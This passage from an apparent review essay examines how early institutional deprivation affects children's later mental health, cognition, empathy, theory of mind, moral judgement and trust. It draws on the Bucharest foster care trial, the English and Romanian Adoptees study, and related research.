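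The effects were generally steady over time, except for those on externalising problems. There, the difference between the groups was close to zero in early childhood and became moderate and significant in adolescence. Perhaps a secure early relationship matters most for conduct when a teenager begins to spend time away from adults. Equally, the questionnaires changed as the children grew, and later versions may have picked up problems that earlier ones missed.

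Irritability at 16 shows a similar pattern. Niu and colleagues asked the young people and their caregivers six questions about temper and anger, scored from 0 to 12 in total. The care-as-usual group averaged 3.8, the foster group 2.6 and those who had never lived in an institution 1.3, so foster care closed about half of the gap. The effect only just reached statistical significance, but it remained after adjusting for how easily upset the children had been before randomisation. Teenagers who had spent a larger share of their lives in institutions were more irritable, and so were those not living with a family at 16. These last two findings are correlations, and an irritable teenager may also be harder to keep in a family.

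Mark Wade of Boston Children's Hospital, who worked on the trial's mental health results, says in Larkin's *Foster Care May Curb Mental Health Problems of Institutionalized Children* that nothing replaces the emotional support and one-to-one stimulation of a primary caregiver. The trial's results in adolescence support him. Foster children who were still with their first foster family had fewer symptoms than those who had moved, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and did better on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. The two groups had not differed in these respects before randomisation. Guyon-Harris and colleagues reported in 2021 that better early caregiving predicted more consistent competence from middle childhood into adolescence.

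### Where foster care made no difference

Foster care had no detectable effect on symptoms of attention deficit and hyperactivity at any age. The interval in the table excludes an improvement of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, so any benefit was small. The researchers placed all the foster children by 33 months of age. That may already have been too late to improve attention, or the children's attention problems may have had causes other than the lack of a caregiver.

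The result for brain activity is less clear. Earlier analyses found more alpha power in the foster group at ages 8 and 12, but the average difference was close to zero when all ages were pooled. Children who moved to families earlier did have more alpha power than those who moved later, so the measure was still informative. The pooled analysis used the same method for every age and may have missed effects that age-specific methods would have detected.

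Age at placement had no overall association with psychological symptoms, although there was a small association in early childhood that had disappeared by the age of eight. The benefit of early placement for IQ, growth and brain activity taken together also faded by adolescence. These results count against using the trial as proof of a sharp cut-off at 24 months. They do not show that early placement is unimportant, since every child in the foster group had a family before the age of three.

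## Adopted children followed into adulthood

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in December 1989, British families adopted many children from Romania's institutions. Michael Rutter began the English and Romanian Adoptees study to follow them. Unlike the Bucharest trial, it could show what happens when a deprived child moves permanently to one family in a prosperous country. Rutter and his colleagues recruited 165 Romanian adoptees and, for comparison, 52 children with no history of deprivation who were adopted within Britain before the age of six months.

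### A natural experiment

Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, describe institutions with extremely poor hygiene, too little food, little personal care and little to see or do. The children adopted from them reached Britain between February 1990 and September 1992, aged between two weeks and 43 months, and most had severe developmental delays. Their new families were mostly well off and stable, and only one adoption broke down. The researchers visited the families when the children were 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25, by which time the adoptees had lived in Britain for about twenty years or more.

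A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that sorts people into groups almost as a lottery would. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, the fall of the regime came close to being one. The children had entered the institutions very early in life, and virtually none left before 1989, so how long a child stayed depended mainly on the child's age when the regime fell. A girl born in 1987 stayed two or three years however charming she was, whereas agencies in Goldfarb's New York could have placed a charming child with a family early.

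The researchers divided the Romanian adoptees into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent longer. The first group included 21 children who had come straight from their own families.

### From age six to the mid-twenties

For most outcomes, the researchers asked about three symptoms at each age and counted how many a person had. For disinhibited social engagement, for example, they asked parents whether the child was too friendly with strangers, intrusive, or unaware of social boundaries. Cognitive impairment meant an IQ below 80. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues report the differences between groups in log odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A difference of 0 means the two groups are alike, 1 means the odds of having more symptoms are about 2.7 times as high, 2 means about 7 times, and 3 means about 20 times.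 These multiples are larger than a comparison of percentages would give, partly because the model allows for each person's lasting tendency to have symptoms.

The table compares adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution with the British adoptees.

| Outcome | Age 6 | Age 11 | Age 15 | Ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism symptoms | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
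| Inattention and overactivity | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| IQ below 80 | 4.4 | 5.4 | no estimate | 0.6 |
| Emotional problems, parents' reports | −0.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Emotional problems, own reports | not asked | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Conduct problems, parents' reports | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Most of these estimates have standard errors between 0.5 and 1, so small changes from one age to the next mean little. The first three problems were present at age 6 and remained in the mid-twenties. The gap in autism symptoms widened between 6 and 11 because the British adoptees' symptoms fell while those of the long-deprived children hardly changed. The Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution resembled the British adoptees at most ages and on most outcomes.

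Cognitive impairment, by contrast, was far more common in the long-deprived group at 6 and 11, but the difference had almost gone by the mid-twenties. The group's average scores had not quite caught up, at 93 to 96 compared with about 103 for the others (Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues, 2016, *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*). The adults also took a shorter test than they had as children. Even so, these scores are much better than in Bucharest, where the foster group averaged 73.5 at 18, although the tests differed and the families were very different.

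IQ was also the only outcome that the researchers tested directly. Most of the other information came from parents, who knew where their children had come from and may have noticed more lasting damage if they expected it. This bias can hardly explain all the differences, because 36 per cent of the long-deprived adults were unemployed, compared with 14 per cent of the British adoptees, and 43 per cent had made significant use of mental health services between the ages of 15 and 23, compared with 10 per cent.

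Emotional problems such as low mood and worry came later. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues describe a sharp rise between age 15 and adulthood. The adoptees' own reports fit that description well, but the parents' reports fit it less well because they show a clear gap by age 11. The adoptees may have become unhappy because of the difficulties they already had, in school and then at work. Alternatively, early deprivation may have left their stress systems oversensitive in a way that showed only under the pressures of adult life.

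Of the 72 long-deprived adoptees whom the researchers assessed as adults, 15 (21 per cent) had not met the criteria for a problem at any age. Eighteen had met them at every age, and the other 39 at some assessments but not others. A person could fall below the cut-off and still have some symptoms, so the 15 were not necessarily free of difficulties. Even so, deprivation this long and severe does not always lead to problems that meet the criteria. Preliminary work suggests that genetic differences are one reason why some children did better than others.

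### The six-month step

Earlier analyses of these children found that problems jumped among those who had stayed in an institution for between 6 and 12 months, rather than rising steadily with the length of the stay. Kennedy and colleagues looked for a further rise in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) among the adults. They found ADHD in 34 per cent of those who had stayed for 6 to 24 months and 23 per cent of those who had stayed longer. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the later months added to the harm. However, scans of some of the same adults showed that brain volume was lower for each extra month spent in an institution.

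The jump comes at about the age when infants ordinarily start to prefer particular people, and it is tempting to conclude that they need company most from then on. The study cannot establish this, because

time in the institution = age on leaving − age on entering

and nearly all the children entered within a few months of birth. Time in the institution and age on leaving were therefore almost the same number. Perhaps the first six months matter little and later deprivation does the damage. Or perhaps any child can withstand a few months of deprivation at any age. To tell these apart, researchers would need children who had lived with their mothers until, say, their first birthday and then spent eight months in an institution.

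Children who left the institutions later had also spent less time with their new families when the researchers tested them, which was a problem in Bucharest too. The adult follow-up reduces this problem. At six, a child adopted at 36 months had lived in a family for three years and a child adopted at 3 months for almost six. By 24, they had lived in a family for 21 years and almost 24 years, and a difference of nearly three years is unlikely to matter much at that age.

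Deaths may also have hidden a steady rise in harm with longer stays. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues mention estimates that infections killed 40 per cent of the children each winter. If that is roughly right, only about 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) would have survived two winters, and the survivors were probably hardier than those who died. The children who stayed longest could therefore have looked no worse than those who left after a year, even if the extra time had harmed them.

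### Adults who are too friendly

Disinhibited social engagement is less dramatic in an adult than in a toddler, who may walk off with strangers. The interviewers asked parents whether their grown son or daughter seemed too eager to approach strangers, made very personal comments to new acquaintances or asked them intrusive questions, and seemed unaware of how close to get to unfamiliar people. Asking a new colleague about her divorce within five minutes of meeting her would be an example.

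Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2017), in *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, found a sixfold increase in disinhibited social engagement among adults who had spent more than six months in an institution. The behaviour overlapped with autism and ADHD symptoms but was not in itself related to wider mental health problems or difficulty with daily life. The researchers call it largely clinically benign.

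Other findings are less reassuring. Guyon-Harris, Humphreys and colleagues followed the Bucharest children in *Disinhibited Social Engagement Disorder in Early Childhood Predicts Reduced Competence* and found that early signs of the disorder were associated with lower competence in early adolescence. This result is compatible with the more reassuring one if the early behaviour is a marker of severe deprivation that harms children in other ways. The review by Pasalich and colleagues also reports that disinhibited adult adoptees scored higher on callous-unemotional traits than equally deprived adoptees who were not disinhibited. But in a small clinical sample from the same review, all 15 children with both attachment disorders had significant callous traits, and none of the 5 with only the disinhibited kind did. Overfriendliness by itself need not mean a lack of concern for others, though five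 children are very few.

This overfriendliness has lasted twenty years in Britain, where it mostly embarrasses people. If it were only a habit learned on the ward, it should have faded without reward, so its persistence favours the view that wariness of strangers needs some early experience to develop properly. This is not conclusive, because some strangers do respond warmly and may keep the habit going.

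### Quasi-autism in adulthood

Rutter's group noticed that some adoptees behaved in many ways like autistic children. *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children Adopted After Early Care Breakdown* (Green, Leadbitter and colleagues, 2016) lists difficulty forming selective friendships, little give-and-take with others, and unusual eye contact and gesture. It gives the rate as 6.3 per cent of the 165 children at age six, with a similar number showing part of the pattern. Rutter called it quasi-autism because it differed from ordinary autism. These children approached other people unusually often, had intense narrow interests, and at first had relatively few communication problems. Girls had it about as often as boys, and it seemed to be fading between the ages of four and six.

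Quasi-autism persisted into adulthood. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (2023), Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues compared three groups in their mid-twenties. They identified quasi-autism in 28 children altogether, all of whom had spent more than six months in an institution, and left out two with biological conditions such as fetal alcohol syndrome.

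| Adult outcome | Little or no deprivation (116) | Long deprivation, no quasi-autism (75) | Long deprivation, quasi-autism (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 11% | 26% | 59% |
| Registered as disabled | 1% | 6% | 44% |
| Never lived independently | 25% | 23% | 50% |
| Difficulty handling money | 22% | 43% | 83% |
| Ever in a romantic relationship | 88% | 86% | 57% |
| Life satisfaction (average score) | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

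Because some people had dropped out, the last column covers at most about two dozen adults. The differences in work and disability are large enough to be credible despite the small sample. Quasi-autism predicted poor mental health and daily functioning even after the researchers adjusted for ADHD, disinhibited behaviour and IQ. The adults' repetitive behaviours had eased somewhat over the years, but their communication problems had worsened.

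Adults who had almost no responsive company for their first months or years were about as satisfied with their lives as other adoptees, and they rated their relationships with their adoptive parents just as highly. As children, they had sought people out more than ordinary autistic children do. But they lacked skill at the back-and-forth of dealing with people, and they did worse on theory-of-mind tests at 11. Wanting company seems to need much less early experience than knowing how to keep an interaction going.

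Autism is strongly heritable, so some of these children might have been autistic wherever they grew up. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues consider whether the families who gave up their children had an unusually high risk of autism. Poverty-related risk factors before and around birth were probably common in these families, but their known effects are far too small to explain so many cases. This does not rule out inherited risk, although the distinctive features of quasi-autism suggest that it was not ordinary autism. Parents are also unlikely to have given up babies because they were autistic, since they usually did so within months of birth, before signs of autism are easy to see. The long-deprived adoptees without quasi-autism also had more autism symptoms than the comparison group, as one would expect if deprivation caused such symptoms to varying degrees in many children.

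### Inattention, callousness and rules

Using parents' reports, Kennedy and colleagues found that 19 per cent of the long-deprived adoptees met the criteria for ADHD at 15 and 29 per cent in adulthood. Among the comparison group of British adoptees and Romanian adoptees who had left institutions within six months, the rates were 5.6 per cent at 15 and 3.8 per cent in adulthood. Although ordinary ADHD tends to ease with age, 70 per cent of the long-deprived adoptees who had it at 15 still had it as adults. Nine others first met the criteria as adults but had shown raised symptoms since they were six. The apparent rise was not statistically reliable and may partly reflect a change from interviews to questionnaires.

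ADHD was equally common in men and women, and most of those who had it were more inattentive than restless. Among the long-deprived adults, 88 per cent of the 17 who met the criteria were unemployed, compared with 24 per cent of those who did not.

The same 17 also account for most of the callousness in the group. Their parents gave them an average of 35.8 out of 72 on the questionnaire for callous-unemotional traits. Long-deprived adults without ADHD averaged 26.7, almost the same as the 26.0 of adults with little or no deprivation. Some of the questions concern effort at school or work, so a person who cannot concentrate may score high without caring less about other people. For most of the long-deprived adoptees, the questionnaire gives no sign that concern for others failed to develop. Nobody measured this concern when they arrived, so the scores cannot show whether they already had it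 or developed it in their new homes.

The evidence on rules is more limited. Parents of the long-deprived adults reported more dishonesty, fighting and defiance than parents of British adoptees did. The adoptees' own reports showed no such difference at any age, and their average scores for conduct disorder were close to those of the general population. People who spent up to 43 months in an institution can evidently learn to follow ordinary rules, but a questionnaire about bad behaviour provides little evidence of whether they regard those rules as binding on everyone.

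### Whether the adoptive home made a difference

*Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the adoptees' later lives might explain why their outcomes varied so much. The researchers combined bullying, the adoptive mother's psychological distress, and stressful events between ages 11 and 15 into one score for family and peer adversity. A second score, for professional help, covered psychological therapy and special educational support by age 11. They then tested how well each score predicted the change in symptoms from age 11 to the mid-twenties, allowing for sex, age and time in the institution.

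The table gives standardised coefficients. A value of −0.29 means that children whose score was one standard deviation higher had a rate of change 0.29 standard deviations lower. A negative value is an improvement for symptoms, and a positive value is an improvement for IQ.

| Change from 11 to adulthood | Professional help | Family and peer adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Autism symptoms | −0.29 | −0.08 |
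| Disinhibited social engagement | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| ADHD symptoms | −0.34 | −0.13 |
| IQ | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Adult mental health problems (level, not change) | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The first four figures for professional help are the only statistically significant ones in the table. Therapy was linked mainly to improvement in ADHD and disinhibited behaviour, and educational support to improvement in autism symptoms and IQ.

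These figures are easy to over-read, and Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues themselves say that they cannot show cause. Children with more autism symptoms at 11 had received more help, since 40 per cent of them had had therapy against 14 per cent of the rest. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average whatever anybody does. Suppose that symptoms at 11 and 24 correlate at 0.6 and that the children who got help started 0.7 standard deviations worse. They would then be expected to improve by

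(1 − 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.28 standard deviations

more than the others, even if the help were useless. Two findings suggest that something like this was happening. Children who had spent longer in institutions also improved more in autism symptoms, disinhibited behaviour and IQ, and before any adjustment, children who had met *more* adversity improved more in autism and ADHD symptoms. Bullying is an unlikely cure for either. On the other side, the link between help and improvement was of similar size in children with high and low autism symptoms at 11, which is not what one would expect if it came only from the worst cases drifting back.

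The adoptive home may have mattered even though the study found no effect of family adversity. Nearly all the homes were good, so, as in most twin studies, they differed too little for the analysis to detect much. The study also could not measure the effect of adoption itself, because every child in it was adopted and it had no comparison group of children who stayed behind. The children's rapid catch-up after arrival and later recovery in IQ suggest that adoption helped a great deal.

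### Birth, hunger and the missing quarter

The fall of the regime prevented officials from releasing the most promising children early, but the two Romanian groups still differed. Any baby who arrived in Britain under six months old after June 1990 was born after the regime fell, whereas most of the children with long stays were born under it. The mothers in the two groups may have given up their children for different reasons, and some institutions may have improved in between. Adoptive parents could also have chosen the healthiest toddlers they saw, which, like the deaths from infection, would make long deprivation look less harmful than it was.

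The researchers know little about what happened before birth. Among the British adoptees, 12 per cent weighed less than 2,500 grams at birth, compared with 22 per cent of the Romanian children with short stays and 33 per cent of those with long ones. Adjusting for birth weight and sex did not change the results. The effects of deprivation are also much larger than those other studies have found for smoking, drinking or stress in pregnancy. A check on a handful of genes found no differences between the Romanian groups, but testing so few genes can rule out very little.

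Hunger is harder to rule out, because most of these children were underfed. Kennedy and colleagues counted a child as undernourished if its weight on arrival was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the British average. Among the long-deprived adults, 71 per cent of those with ADHD had been undernourished, compared with 83 per cent of those without it, so low weight does not distinguish the two groups. But the test is weak because so few of the children were well fed, and weight on arrival is a poor measure of what a child ate, or failed to absorb, over two years.

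About a quarter of the adoptees had left the study by adulthood. They had mostly resembled those who stayed, except that families were more likely to drop out if parents had earlier reported lower or average levels of emotional problems in the adoptee. This may have inflated the adult rates of these problems, although the rise also appears in the adoptees' own reports.

### Nurseries with toys, staff and no one in particular

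None of these checks can show which part of the deprivation did the harm, because the Romanian institutions withheld food, hygiene, play and company together. A British study by the psychologists Jill Hodges and Barbara Tizard came closer to isolating one part. The children in it had lived in residential nurseries that fed them properly and gave them toys, books and plenty of adults to talk to. However, the nurseries discouraged staff from forming relationships with individual children, according to *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* (Kay, Green and Sharma, 2016). Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)* reports that the study began with 65 children who had entered care in early infancy, and that the follow-up ran to age 16.

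Early on, some of the children were clinging, attention-seeking and friendly to anyone, while others were withdrawn and unresponsive. Psychiatrists later based their definitions of the two attachment disorders partly on these descriptions. Most of the children left for adoptive families or returned to a biological parent.

Hodges and Tizard concluded that children who had been deprived of close attachments in their first years could still form them later, if the new parents worked at it. At 16, most of the adopted teenagers had close relationships with their parents, but those who had gone back to a biological parent were much less likely to. Both groups had more trouble than other teenagers with people outside the family. They sought adults' approval more and were less likely to have a special friend. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a later review, reports that the children's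 IQ became normal but most continued to have seriously disturbed attachments. This account of their attachments is hard to reconcile with what Hodges and Tizard wrote about the adopted group, though it fits the children who went home better.

The children were not randomly assigned to adoption, and only a few dozen remained in the study by age 16. Parents who took back a child were often poorer than the adoptive parents and less sure that they wanted the child, so the contrast between the two groups may reflect differences between the families as much as between the children. The troubles outside the family are more informative because they appeared in both groups, so they probably date from the nursery.

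Comparing the nursery children with the Romanian adoptees suggests that the lack of a steady caregiver is enough to produce overfriendliness and difficulty with friends, even when a child has food, toys and conversation. Low IQ seems to result only from the wider neglect that the Romanian adoptees experienced. The cause of inattention is less clear, because Sonuga-Barke and colleagues cite studies that found similar problems in children from institutions with much better care. Quasi-autism may occur only when responsive people are almost completely absent. The nursery children had many adults who responded to them, even if none of them stayed, but researchers in the 1970s were not looking for autism in such children and could have missed milder cases.

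## Tests of empathy and moral judgement

Apart from IQ scores, most of the evidence on the Romanian adoptees came from their parents. Laboratory tests depend less on how a parent sees the child, because the researcher records how the child responds to a face or a story, or what the child decides to do with some coins. But the child has to pay attention and follow instructions, often in a language learned late, and children from institutions may find that hard whatever they feel about other people.

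### Recognising emotions

Monkeys raised alone could not use another monkey's frightened face to prevent a shock. Researchers have found much milder deficits in socially deprived children, and some studies have found none.

In Bucharest, researchers recorded young children's electrical brain responses to happy, angry, fearful and sad faces. *Effects of Early Neglect Experience on Recognition and Processing of Facial Expressions*, a review, reports that institutionalised and family-reared children responded to the emotions in similar ways. However, a toddler's brain may register a fearful face even if the toddler doesn't know what fear is.

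In *False belief and emotion understanding in post-institutionalized children*, Tarullo, Bruce and Gunnar (2007) tested 40 children adopted from institutions abroad, 40 adopted from foster care abroad, and 40 living with their birth parents. The groups did not differ in how well they understood emotions once the researchers controlled for verbal ability.

A Greek study, *Mentalizing and Attachment From Infancy to Young Adulthood* (Zournatzidis, Vorria and colleagues, 2026), did find a gap between children who had grown up with their parents and children who had lived in a residential nursery before being adopted at 22 months on average. At age four, the children watched puppets act out short scenes and chose the face that fitted each one, and the adopted children did worse. The nursery's physical care, talk and activities were about as good as those in the day-care centres that the comparison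 children had attended, and its staff interacted with the infants as often as the comparison mothers did with theirs. But the staff's responses suited the infants less well, which is a plausible cause of the gap.

A low score on such tests does not always mean that a child cannot recognise emotions. Kerr-Davis, Westlake and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Relationship Between Maltreatment and Mentalization*, mention evidence that maltreated young people can be better than others at recognising anger and fear. A child who expects anger will notice angry faces but also misread some calm ones. *Maltreatment and Emotion Recognition Among Brazilian Adolescents* found errors of both kinds, which were associated with neglect in particular.

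### Understanding other minds

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A child watches one doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and a second doll move it to a box. The child then has to say where the first doll will look for the marble. Most children get this right from about the age of four, while younger ones tend to point to the box, where the marble really is.

Tarullo and colleagues found that the children from institutions scored lower on a false-belief task than the children living with their birth parents, even after allowing for verbal ability. The children from foster care did not differ reliably from either group. Almost half of the children from institutions scored below chance, but roughly half would do so if the whole group were guessing.

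Results on these tests depend heavily on whether researchers allow for language. Geren, Snedeker and Shafto (2017) compared internationally adopted preschoolers with children who spoke English from birth and had reached the same level of English. The two groups did about equally well on standard verbal tests of theory of mind, although the adopted children were nearly three years older. On tests that needed less language, the adopted children did better. If the researchers had used only the standard tests and compared children of the same age, they would probably have reported a delay in understanding minds that was largely a delay in English. The adopted children had not necessarily lived in institutions.

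Language is a less likely explanation for the Romanian adoptees, who had lived in Britain for most of their lives when Colvert, Rutter and colleagues (2008), in *Do Theory of Mind and Executive Function Deficits Underlie the Adverse Outcomes*, tested them at 11. The children heard the Strange Stories, in which characters say things they do not literally mean, and had to explain why. The Romanian adoptees did worse than the British ones, especially if they had spent more than six months in an institution. Kerr-Davis and colleagues give the test statistic as 6.77, with 2 and 179 degrees of freedom, which implies that the differences between groups accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores:

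(2 × 6.77) / (2 × 6.77 + 179) ≈ 0.07

The correlation between time in deprivation and score was −0.37, a moderate effect with a lot of overlap between the groups.

Colvert and colleagues also gave the children the Stroop task, which measures executive function, the ability to control one's attention and hold back an automatic response. The children had to name the colour of the ink a word was printed in and ignore the word itself. The Romanian adoptees did worse on this task too. Statistically, the two deficits together accounted for part of the link between deprivation and quasi-autism, but probably for none of the link with overfriendliness, so a child who understands other people's minds can apparently still be willing to walk off with a stranger.

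According to Tarullo and Gunnar (2005), Kreppner and colleagues found that four-year-old Romanian adoptees pretended and took on roles less than British adoptees did, even after adjusting for cognitive and verbal ability. The deficit was the same whether they had left Romania before six months of age or between 6 and 24 months. Yet the early leavers resembled the British adoptees on most later outcomes, so less pretending at four need not lead to lasting trouble with people.

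Abuse may affect theory of mind more than ordinary neglect does. Kerr-Davis and colleagues describe an American study in which 56 per cent of 203 maltreated children understood false beliefs, compared with 71 per cent of other children from poor families. Physical abuse and emotional maltreatment each predicted worse performance, but neglect did not. Most neglected children still have someone who talks to them, which may be why their results differ from those of children on the Romanian wards. However, *Theory of Mind Development in School-Aged Left-Behind Children in Rural China* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports lower scores on the Strange Stories even among children whose parents had moved away for work for at least six months.

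There is some evidence of recovery. Zournatzidis and colleagues interviewed 42 of the Greek adoptees at about 24, along with 26 comparison adults, about their childhood relationships. They scored, from −1 to 9, how well each person explained behaviour by thoughts and feelings. The adoptees averaged 2.83 and the comparison adults 2.73, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.43 to 0.57), so a moderate deficit remains possible. Age at adoption made no detectable difference. But the adoptees' institution was much better than the Romanian ones, and talking thoughtfully about one's parents is a different skill from reading a stranger's face. Zournatzidis and colleagues cite work by Golm and colleagues in which some adults who had lived in institutions still did worse than other adoptees at recognising emotions.

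### Concern for others

Researchers usually measure concern for others by asking about it. A review of 22 studies by Pasalich and colleagues shows how much the results depend on whom they ask and how. Half of the studies covered foster care or care by relatives, so many of the children had suffered more from abuse at home than from a lack of company.

On average, children in care scored higher than other children for callous-unemotional traits. Five studies of children or adolescents used the same questionnaire, and in three of them the average was above the cut-off for elevated traits. But when the Romanian adoptees were 15, their parents' ratings averaged above the cut-off for parent reports, while their own ratings averaged below the cut-off for self-reports. Adoptees with lasting problems such as quasi-autism also scored higher than the rest on their parents' ratings but not on their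 own. Adolescents may hide their indifference, or parents may mistake awkwardness for indifference.

Six studies compared people who had been in care with people who had not, and each found more callousness in the care group in at least one analysis. Two of the six began with young offenders and looked back at their childhoods, a design that Bowlby had criticised. If care caused the callousness, people who spent longer in care should be more callous, but neither of the two studies that examined time in care found this. The quality of care may have varied too little in their samples for length of stay to matter.

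Other results are harder to fit together. In an American sample of adolescents in foster care, those with higher callousness scores were also more anxious, depressed and lonely, which fits the idea that some children suppress feelings they cannot bear. Among the Romanian adoptees, callousness was not linked to anxiety or depression. In a study of young Canadian women who had been in foster care, neglect by their parents predicted lower psychopathic traits. All of these women had left their families for some reason, and the neglected ones may have been those who escaped violence, so this result does not mean that neglect is protective.

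None of this shows that children raised with little company grow up without concern for others. Pasalich and colleagues stress that many children in care have normal empathy for their age, and that few researchers have tried to find out why.

### Judging accidents

To understand how someone applies a rule against harm, researchers have to separate what a person meant to do from what happened. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018) did this in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*. They compared 35 boys and young men aged 12 to 19 from a residential centre in Cali, Colombia, with 22 others of similar age and schooling from the same district who lived with their biological families. Baez and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how institutionalised adolescents judge harmful acts.

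Each participant read 24 stories and rated a person's action in each from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). For example, a man might serve a friend mushrooms he has picked, believing they are either safe or poisonous, and the friend might or might not fall ill. The table shows the four combinations. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from each published test statistic, F, as √(F × (1/35 + 1/22)).

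| What the person meant | What happened | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | about 0.3, not significant |
| No harm | Harm (an accident) | about 1.1, p < 0.001 |
| Harm | No harm (a failed attempt) | about 0.3, not significant |
| Harm | Harm | about 0.3, not significant |

The institutionalised group judged accidents much more harshly than the comparison group. They also rated an accident as worse than a failed attempt to hurt somebody, while the comparison group rated the attempt as worse. The gap for accidents shrank but remained significant after adjusting for executive function, which was weaker in the institutionalised group.

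In a second task, the participants watched 11 short picture sequences in which one person hurt another deliberately or by accident, or in which nothing harmful happened, and answered five questions about each. The institutionalised adolescents mistook accidents for deliberate acts more often than the comparison group did, though this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for executive function. They also wanted heavier punishment for accidents, and this difference remained significant after the adjustment. Their ratings of how sad they felt for the victim and how upset the scene made them did not differ reliably from those of the comparison group.

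Baez and colleagues measured theory of mind with 17 photographs of people's eyes. Participants chose which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling, so guessing would give about 4 right answers. The institutionalised group averaged 7.8 and the comparison group 10.1, a gap of about 0.9 of a standard deviation. Participants who did better on this test judged accidents more leniently (standardised coefficient 0.41). Belonging to the institutionalised group still predicted harsher judgement after accounting for test scores, so weaker theory of mind explained only part of the difference between the groups. The test is an imperfect measure of theory of mind because it depends heavily on recognising emotions in faces.

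These adolescents evidently had a rule against harming people. They condemned deliberate harm about as strongly as the others did, and they also condemned failed attempts, where only the intention was bad. So they could take a bad intention into account, but they were less ready than the others to excuse accidental harm. Younger children judge similarly. At about four they tend to give outcomes more weight than intentions, and between five and eleven they become readier to excuse accidents.

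The two tasks may reveal different problems. In the picture task, a boy who wants an accidental shove punished because he thinks it was deliberate has misread the facts but is applying the ordinary rule. The stories state what the person believed, so misreading is a less likely explanation, and the boy seems to give that belief less weight. He may have learned this attitude. Some of these boys had suffered abuse, and a household or institution that punishes a child for every broken plate, accidental or not, would teach him that accidents are no excuse. Baez and colleagues did not test this explanation.

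The study is also weak evidence about *early* deprivation. The boys had entered the centre at ten and a half on average and had been there for about five years, so most had had years of family life, however bad, in which to learn that hurting people is wrong. With groups this small, the study would miss a real gap of half a standard deviation about half the time, so smaller differences in how they judged deliberate harm remain possible. Participants also only rated stories. None had to keep a rule when nobody was watching, or object when somebody else broke one.

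### Trusting other people

Pitula, Wenner and colleagues (2016), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, studied how adopted adolescents decide whether to trust their peers. They tested 53 adolescents adopted from institutions abroad into American families at about one year of age on average, and 33 raised in their birth families. The participants were about 13. In each round they decided whether to share coins with a different anonymous peer, who might return a larger number or keep everything. The peers were mostly reliable in some blocks of rounds and mostly unreliable in others. In a separate lottery, the participants faced the same choices and odds with a computer.

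The lottery matters because a child who keeps the coins may dislike risk rather than distrust peers. The comparison group tended to share more with peers than they put into the lottery, and kept sharing even when some peers gave nothing back. The adopted children, especially those adopted after their first birthday, risked less on peers than on a lottery with the same odds, and quickly changed what they did when peers returned or kept the coins.

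Pitula and colleagues point out that the adopted adolescents may have been the more accurate judges, since they responded to how people behaved. They lacked the readiness to give strangers the benefit of the doubt. That readiness could come from a norm of generosity, warmth towards peers or slow learning, and the game cannot distinguish these. Pitula and colleagues interpret the result as support for a sensitive period for trust, but the children adopted later had also been deprived for longer, the same problem as in the Romanian studies.

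Early loss does not always reduce trust. In *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS*, the orphans trusted their partners in 64 to 76 per cent of decisions, depending on whether they had first been excluded or included, while the comparison group did so in 56 to 58 per cent. The orphans had not necessarily grown up in institutions. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* found that trust grew less during adolescence in those who reported a difficult family life. Children who have been let down may well treat strangers differently from children who never had anyone to rely on.

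### Comparing children who differ in other ways

All these studies compare children who were not assigned to care at random. Of the 42 Greek adoptees, 20 had entered the nursery because their mothers were in serious financial or social difficulty, while the mothers of the other 22 had problems such as intellectual disability, mental disorder or drug addiction. Children may inherit some of the traits that led to their placement, or suffer harm from drugs before birth. Callous behaviour can also make placements break down, so a child may have spent time in several homes because he was hard to live with. Selection can also work the other way. Families did not adopt 19 of the 86 infants in the Greek nursery, and the researchers did not follow those 19, who may have had the most difficulties.

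Low IQ is a problem for almost every test that uses stories or instructions. In Bucharest, the care-as-usual group's IQ at 18 was about 30 points below that of young people who had never lived in an institution, or 2 standard deviations. If IQ and scores on a theory-of-mind test correlated at 0.4, the expected gap on the test would be

0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations

even if deprivation had done nothing specific to social understanding. Baez and colleagues avoided much of this problem, because their groups scored about the same on a test of reasoning with patterns. More often the groups differ in several ways at once. In *Previous institutionalization is associated with elevated functional connectivity*, the adopted adolescents differed from the comparison group in intelligence, age and family income.

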